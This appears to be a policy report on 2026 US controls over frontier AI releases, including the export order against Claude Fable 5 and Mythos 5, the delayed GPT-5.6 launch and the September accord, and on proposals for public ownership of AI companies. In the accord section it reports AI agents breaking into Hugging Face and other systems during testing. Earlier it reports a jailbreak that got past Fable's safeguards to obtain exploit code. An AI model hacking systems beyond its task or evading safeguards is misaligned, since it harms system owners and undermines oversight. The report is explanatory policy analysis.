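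They also show that the government treated frontier models as something its forces and agencies needed, but Anthropic as one supplier among several. It could not have treated TSMC that way, because no other manufacturer could have replaced TSMC's advanced chips in the seven months the Pentagon took to replace Claude.

Mythos was the closest thing to an exception, because for a short time no other company had a model with the same cyber abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched them by early May.

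## US control over model releases, from the June order to the September accord

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back its own. By the end of September it had persuaded six companies to accept outside audits. It did this without a new law. The order President Trump signed at the start of June made government review of new models voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export law to take much stronger action.

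### Why the policy changed

Trump began his second term by removing controls on AI. On his first day, he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated most regulation as an obstacle in a race with China (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, made that position harder to hold. Earlier language models could find weaknesses in software but were poor at identifying which ones an attacker could use. Mythos could identify these and combine several previously unknown flaws into one attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws by May. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, so it matters a lot whether they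 or attackers get such a model first.

Anthropic gave Mythos to a few selected companies. OpenAI opened its security tools to thousands of developers and kept a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who defend critical infrastructure, as Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports. When two companies have similar models, how far the ability spreads depends largely on the company with looser rules, so officials could not rely on one cautious developer to limit it.

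They could not rely on American developers alone either. Klare notes that experts expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to have comparable tools soon. Restricting the American models would give defenders some time to repair their software, but probably not much.

### The May draft and the June order

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the system they were planning to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. On 19 May, the White House showed companies a milder draft, under which developers would voluntarily submit certain models at least 90 days before release.

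Ninety days is still a long time in this industry, since OpenAI had needed only about a month to match Mythos. Reportedly, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Trump put off the signing on 21 May, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE reported that he also did so partly because several chief executives had said they could not attend the ceremony.

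Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the review to at most 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

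1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
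4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so public release can take longer. The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. Developers also cannot enforce it, because the order creates no rights that anyone can use in court against the government.

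The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked any request that looked like dangerous cyber work.

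The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

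According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the result easier for others to check.

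The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. But Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists rated Fable's safeguards more highly than the letter implied.

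The government still had a reason to act quickly. Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the same abilities. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has bypassed those safeguards can't yet know whether the problem is small. That uncertainty justifies a pause of a few days more easily than one of 18 days.

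Anthropic had already done much of what the June order asked for. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private specialists, for thousands of hours in total. The model was still recalled three days after release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

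#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends these fairly often to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

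Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for keeping a model from civilians in Canada.

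Both powers also apply only to exports. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the industry has relied on that advice since. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the bureau control remote use, which suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

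The government's best argument is that if a Chinese company can copy part of Fable by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then selling those answers gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of that code. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation has become cheap and common, but it is closer to the existing rules than the department's reading is.

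Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

#### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to trusted partners and their foreign employees. According to 9to5Mac, the partners were more than 100 American institutions. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

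In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the computing power and staff went well beyond anything in the June order.

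### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

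OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed clearance from the government, and that in practice OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI described the arrangement more softly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government.

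The model's abilities were similar to those that had worried officials in April. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the strongest version, Sol, did about as well as the first Mythos while producing a third as much text. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The preview also held back two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra's general performance as close to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

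OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including security staff. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with the company, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released all three versions on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

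Just Security mentioned speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The delay of GPT-5.6 makes a pure grudge less likely, because OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and much better relations with the administration, yet still had to wait. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and were treating other models of that calibre the same way. The government still treated the two companies differently, since OpenAI received a private request before launch and Anthropic received a legal order after it.

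### Whether voluntary review is a licence in practice

On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework that Trump had ordered in June. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration decided not to publish the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a secure setting for up to 30 days, with limits on how much the developer's own employees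 can use it. Those limits could hurt companies whose staff rely on unreleased models for research.

Critics on several sides think this amounts to a licence. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before turning against its recent decisions, called it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called it "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

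The administration answers that participation is voluntary. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats that the order authorises no licensing and adds that the administration is not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order.

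For a company with a leading closed model, the review works much like a licence. The company can refuse, but it would risk what happened to Fable. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had called the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the institutions it set up. The export controls soon put pressure on companies to use those institutions. Google gave the government access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July.

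In other ways the system is weaker than a licence. Developers whose models are well below the frontier can ignore it, and apparently so can anyone who publishes open weights. It also gives companies less protection. An ordinary licensing office publishes its criteria and must give reasons for its decisions, and rejected applicants can usually appeal. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that ordinary export licence applications get.

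There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train a model to do well on known tests, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. There seems to be much less reason to keep the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners secret. Small developers told Nolan that customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved, and a company can't compete for that approval without knowing how to get it.

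### The September accord

The June order dealt with people misusing models. Over the summer, officials also began to worry about models attacking computers that nobody had told them to attack. In July, OpenAI confirmed that during testing its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three similar cases, and Meta disclosed one. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

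On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

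Each signatory promised four layers of checks. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed dates for them, which CNA (2026) reports.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including in cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
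| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These commitments cover more than the June order, which concerned only cyber abilities in the period before release. They also apply during training, when several of the summer's incidents could have been discovered earlier.

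The companies largely check themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published accounting standards and can face legal penalties for bad work. An AI auditor hired by 31 December would start a month before the companies have to settle their own minimum standards, and might have little to audit against until then.

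No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord's deadlines will make it easy to check by February whether each company has an auditor and whether its board committee has met, but judging the quality of the audits will take longer.

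#### "Super intelligence" and the force that oversees it

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order gives the new term the same scope that AI has in existing law, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains. The new term therefore covers even spam filters. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

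The change does not affect which models officials can restrict. It was aimed at public opinion, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The article cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

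Putting an intelligence chief in charge went against one of the main criticisms of the August framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, had argued for oversight of frontier AI by a civilian agency whose work people can see and question. Clayton's office is well placed to judge foreign threats but has little experience of regulating companies in public.

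The force started work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards for those reports. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of being sued. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to work with Clayton's. Prosecutors may have to notify it when they want to open a case involving AI, according to *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

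### Controlling a model and controlling a chip

The Commerce Department used a tool on Fable that it had developed for goods such as chips. Controls on a model like Fable work very differently from controls on goods, and controls on open-weight models differ from both.

| | Advanced chip | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user gets | An object | Answers from a server | The model itself |
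| Whom officials can order to stop | Makers, exporters and data-centre owners | One developer and its cloud partners | The publisher, before publication only |
| Withdrawal after supply | Rarely possible | Within hours | Impossible |
| Main ways round the control | Smuggling and renting abroad | False accounts, resellers, distillation and theft of weights | None needed |
| How long a refusal matters | Years | Weeks or months, until a rival catches up | Not at all after publication |

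Chips must be manufactured, shipped and delivered, so officials can license each sale, count the chips and have a laboratory test samples. Once a chip is in China, though, it keeps working whatever Washington decides. Fable, by contrast, never left the servers that ran it, so Anthropic could withdraw it worldwide in an evening, including from customers who had already paid.

The control on Fable was also much cruder than chip export controls. A chip exporter normally knows a buyer's name and address, even if smugglers sometimes give false ones. An online service may know little more than a customer's email address and payment card. Lutnick's letter concerned foreigners, but it led to Americans losing the model too. Developers could check identity papers, as banks do, but people would buy access through someone else. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign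 laboratories such as DeepSeek already extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically.

Chip controls also have a longer effect than controls on model releases. A country that can't buy advanced chips needs many years to make its own, whereas Mythos was the only model with its abilities for about a month. Holding back a model therefore does little to keep a rival country behind. It is worth doing mainly if somebody uses the delay to repair software, which is why trusted partners get early access.

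Open-weight models limit the government's control further. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody has a list of its users or a way to shut it down. The government might try to stop an American company from publishing weights, although export rules generally exempt software already in wide circulation. It cannot stop the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi. It can slow them only indirectly, by restricting their access to the chips they train on.

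Restricting a closed model makes sense only for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Fable jailbreak exposed no such ability, since Kimi K2.7 could write the same attack code. Mythos 5 without its safeguards probably had such abilities. The August framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Although they are somewhat weaker, an 18-day shutdown gave foreign customers a good reason to consider them, because the US government can't switch them off.

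## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The US government took one company's models offline in June 2026 and delayed another's without owning a share in either. The case for public ownership therefore has to rest on something other than this kind of control. Most proponents want the public to get a share of the profits, because AI may make a few companies enormously rich while other people lose work.

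OpenAI has suggested that leading developers each contribute up to 5% of their shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, with voting rights. A third proposal is for the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic completely if investors abandon them. None of these proposals had been carried out by early December 2026, and President Trump was instead talking about a government stake in Nvidia.

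### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 Intel was losing market share and had heavy debts. Fortune (2026) notes that Trump had leverage because the government had not yet paid Intel all of the large grants it had promised for chip factories. He called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later the two met, Trump suggested that Intel give the government 10% of the company, and Tan agreed.

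Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August describes an agreement under which the Commerce Department would pay Intel $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company. The average price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. All of the money had already been promised under the CHIPS Act: $5.7 billion in factory grants, which would be paid early, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence.

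Intel gave up a tenth of its equity for money it already expected, but it got easier terms. When the deal closed on 27 August, the department dropped the grant agreement's construction milestones, most rules about Intel's workforce, and its own right to part of the cash from successful factories, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date.

The government's shares in Intel give it little power. According to Intel's announcement, the government has no board seat and no right to inside information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier discussed non-voting shares, Fortune (2025) reported. The government instead received ordinary voting shares and promised to vote with Intel's board, except on matters such as a proposal that would damage the company's relationship with the government. That promise also strengthens Intel's managers against other shareholders.

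One part of the government's deal with Intel serves a strategic purpose by giving the company's other shareholders a reason to keep its factories. If Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller share of the company.

According to the administration, its deal with Intel needed no new law because Congress had approved the money in 2022 and the two sides were only changing an existing contract. Nobody has tested that view in court. Intel warned its investors that courts or Congress might later find the deal unauthorised, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts have similar doubts about other deals.

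The value of the government's stake in Intel peaked at $61 billion, then fell with Intel's share price to about $41 billion by late October 2026, still more than four times what the government paid. Most chip shares rose over the same period, so the gain is weak evidence of officials' skill as investors. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion.

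The administration has since made many more such deals, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 41 companies with such deals. According to its *Government Ownership Dashboard*, cited in its *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, 22 of the deals were still only announcements in November.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

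OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed a public wealth fund with officials for more than a year before the Financial Times reported the idea in July 2026. OpenAI would donate 1% to 5% of its shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Other developers would give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said the gains could be passed on by putting shares into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

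A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that investors agreed to in November, it would be worth $62.5 billion. If Anthropic, valued at about $2.2 trillion in early December, also gave 5%, the fund would hold roughly $172 billion.

A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill, could pay each of the roughly 340 million Americans about $6 a year from the OpenAI stake at the March valuation, or $25 from the stakes in both companies at their latest valuations. The companies would have to grow many times over before such payments could make up for a lost job.

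Anthropic has suggested a sovereign wealth fund in its policy proposals. But in July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A fund that only OpenAI joined would be smaller and would give the government a reason to favour OpenAI over other developers.

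The Intel method would not work for OpenAI, because the government has no large unpaid grants to the company that it could exchange for shares. According to Axios, a deal with the developers would probably need an act of Congress. Even if the shares were free, someone would have to create the fund, decide who votes its shares and authorise payments to the public.

Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour. The offer came while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. But Altman had been promoting the idea long before that delay, so OpenAI did not invent it to get the model approved.

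### Sanders's bill for half of each company

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. His office describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That phrase could mean different things. For a company with 100 shares, the possibilities are:

| How the company pays | Shares the state gets | Total shares afterwards | State's part of the company |
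|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders hand over half their existing shares | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The company issues new shares equal to half the old number | 50 | 150 | 33.3% |
| The company issues as many new shares as there are old ones | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires the third method, under which the company must pay the tax in newly issued shares. Immediately after payment, the Treasury must hold 50% of all shares. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%, just as if the government had taken half of every shareholder's shares, but the Treasury would deal with one taxpayer instead of thousands of shareholders.

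"One-time" is also misleading, because whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the state an equal number. If the company in the last row sold 20 new shares to raise money, it would have to issue another 20 to the state, bringing the total to 240. The state would keep its 50%, while the original owners would fall from 50% to 41.7%. Without this rule, they would have kept 45.5%. Raising money would therefore dilute the owners more, and companies in this industry need to raise a great deal.

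The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. OpenAI now takes in that much every two days. The bill also covers makers of AI chips, data-centre companies and robotics firms. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. That deadline looks far too short for Google, which builds its models into its search engine and cloud services.

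These shares would carry real power, unlike Intel's. A seven-member commission would vote them and elect as many directors as they allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do the job. The directors elected by the commission would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders.

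The state would also get half of each class of share, apparently including the single share that gives Anthropic's founders a majority of votes. The company would have to issue a second such share to the Treasury, so the founders could not rely on the company's rules to keep control.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of it each year would cost $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.7 trillion even at the latest valuations, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of companies such as Google.

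The source of the $350 billion in cash is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits to distribute, and the bill prohibits payments that would force the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come from very large dividends paid by profitable companies or from voluntary share sales, which would shrink the public's stake.

Sanders's office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. That is only partly right. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would lose money like any other shareholder, and its payments would shrink. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, one of the bill's models, fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,312 a year later.

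The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer in Sanders's bill as unconstitutional, according to *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (Prokerala, 2026). Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses in November. Their victory improves the bill's chances of a serious hearing, but Sanders would have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump could veto it.

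### Nationalisation after a crash

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the condition that the two companies fail in the financial markets. They thought this quite possible in August 2026, because a frontier model loses most of its value within months, the best models perform alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a little worse.

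They would then split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like America's national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The part that runs the models would become a public utility with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

Proponents argue that a product can be very useful and still lose money if competitors keep pushing its price down. A company that fails for this reason may still make models that people need, and the government might be able to buy a valuable research organisation cheaply.

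The argument has two weak points. First, a failed company would come with enormous commitments to buy computing power. A bankruptcy court could cancel many of them, but the new laboratory would still need computers. Second, the company's main asset is its staff, who could leave. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would, but say a collapsing private industry might not offer them much more. But Google would probably survive the collapse and could hire them.

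Investors have so far backed these companies, and Anthropic's record stock-market listing came three months after the essay appeared. The proposal is now best read as a plan for a crash that may never happen. A state-led research project is a separate idea and would not require taking over a company.

### The administration's position

Trump has become more open to government stakes in AI companies but has not committed to taking one. In early June he said that public shares in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). By October he had ruled out nationalising frontier developers in remarks to TIME magazine, as Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. But when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and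 Anthropic* (2026).

Trump then turned to chips. On 23 November he said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about being accused of insider trading. On 1 December officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, although Trump had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed it, arguing that Nvidia needs no help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

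It is also hard to see how Trump would pay for a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia has no grants like Intel's to convert into shares. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in mid-November, so 10% would cost about $360 billion, roughly twelve times what the government has committed to all its stakes. The government could instead get shares in exchange for something else, such as permission to export, but that would look a lot like selling a licence.

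Congress may give the Pentagon clearer powers to buy shares in companies, but not in AI developers. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would let the Pentagon take stakes, until 2037, in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The incoming Democratic majority is more likely to investigate existing stakes than to approve new ones on Trump's terms.

### Sharing money and gaining control

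In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) examines which forms of ownership spread AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. A form of ownership often does one without the other. For example, the "golden share" the government took in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets it veto some decisions but gives it no share of the profits. Representative Pramila Jayapal's draft plan would extend oversight further without the government owning any shares. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and its high-risk systems would need approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

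| Arrangement | Public share of the gains | Public control |
|---|---|---|
| Intel deal | 9.9% | Very little, since the government votes with the board |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Veto over some decisions |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | Up to 5% of each developer | Undecided, but 5% of the votes would not decide much |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and directors with public duties |
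| Nationalisation | All of it, if there is any | Complete |
| Jayapal's charters | None | Approval of companies and risky systems, seats on boards |

Owning shares is an indirect way for a government to control a company. Lutnick's export letter affected Anthropic more in one evening than the government's 9.9% stake in Intel lets it affect Intel in a year. Voting shares do give a government influence over decisions that regulators seldom touch, such as how much a company spends on safety research, but rules can apply to every developer, including those that gave the government no shares.

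If the aim is to raise money, a tax on profits is the obvious alternative to public ownership. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, answered OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax requires no fund and no government shareholder. The best argument for shares is that a company can report losses, as OpenAI has, and pay hardly any tax on profits while its value grows into the trillions. Shares give the public part of that growth, but the public receives cash only when the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares.

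Neither aim has much to do with securing the supply of frontier models. The Intel deal included a penalty for giving up the factories, but OpenAI's offer has no known equivalent, such as a duty to keep serving the government or a ban on sale to foreigners. The proposals are evidence that politicians expect AI to be very profitable, and weaker evidence that they think the country depends on these particular companies.

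### Owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company grows, and may regulate it more leniently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump also personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

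The problem also affects purchasing. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the order against Anthropic in February. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, nobody could have ruled out a financial motive.

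Proponents usually reply that non-voting shares could be put in a separate fund whose managers regulators cannot instruct. If every developer gave the same percentage of its shares, the government would also have less reason to prefer one over another. The federal government already has a financial interest in these companies through its 21% tax on corporate profits, which is a bigger claim than a 5% stake.

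This answers the worry about favouritism fairly well. It does less to prevent lax regulation of the whole industry, because the fund would still gain if officials approved risky models faster. How much that matters depends on the size of the stake. A payment of $25 a year would change few votes, but if every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a president who lowered the companies' share prices by delaying a model would face complaints from voters.

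### Bailouts

Government ownership of shares might also make it harder to let a company fail, because officials would have to explain the loss and voters would lose their payments. Progressive Democrats in the House drafted a resolution in October against rescuing AI companies or the lenders exposed to them, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. They fear a repeat of 2008, when the government rescued banks that had taken on too much risk.

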